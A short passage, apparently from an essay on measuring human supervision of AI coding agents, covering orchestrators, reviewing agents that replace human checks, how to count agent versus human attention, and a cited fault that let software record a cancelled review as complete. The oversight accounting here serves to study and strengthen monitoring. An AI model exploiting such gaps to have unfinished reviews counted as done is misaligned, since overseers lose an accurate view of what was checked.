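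The aircraft experiment suggests that she might not be ready for the exceptions either. Operators whose system fired by default only had to veto bad decisions and change the plan when necessary, but they still lost time because they hadn't noticed problems.

An orchestrator can let one person direct more agents. Whether she can supervise more of them well depends on how many errors it catches that she would have caught herself, and we don't have good measurements of this.

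Agent review should be counted separately from human attention. It adds to the agent-hours, while the person's attended hours may fall. If a reviewing agent spends 3 minutes checking each 12-minute task in place of the programmer, total agent time rises by 25% and the work has less human supervision. An analyst who counted those 3 minutes as human attention would instead record an increase in supervision.

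A useful record would show who or what reviewed each result, which model a reviewing agent used, and whether a person looked at the evidence or only at a summary. It should also confirm that the review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* describes a fault that could let software count a review as complete after it was cancelled. The fix was to require the reviewing process to finish properly and return a valid verdict.
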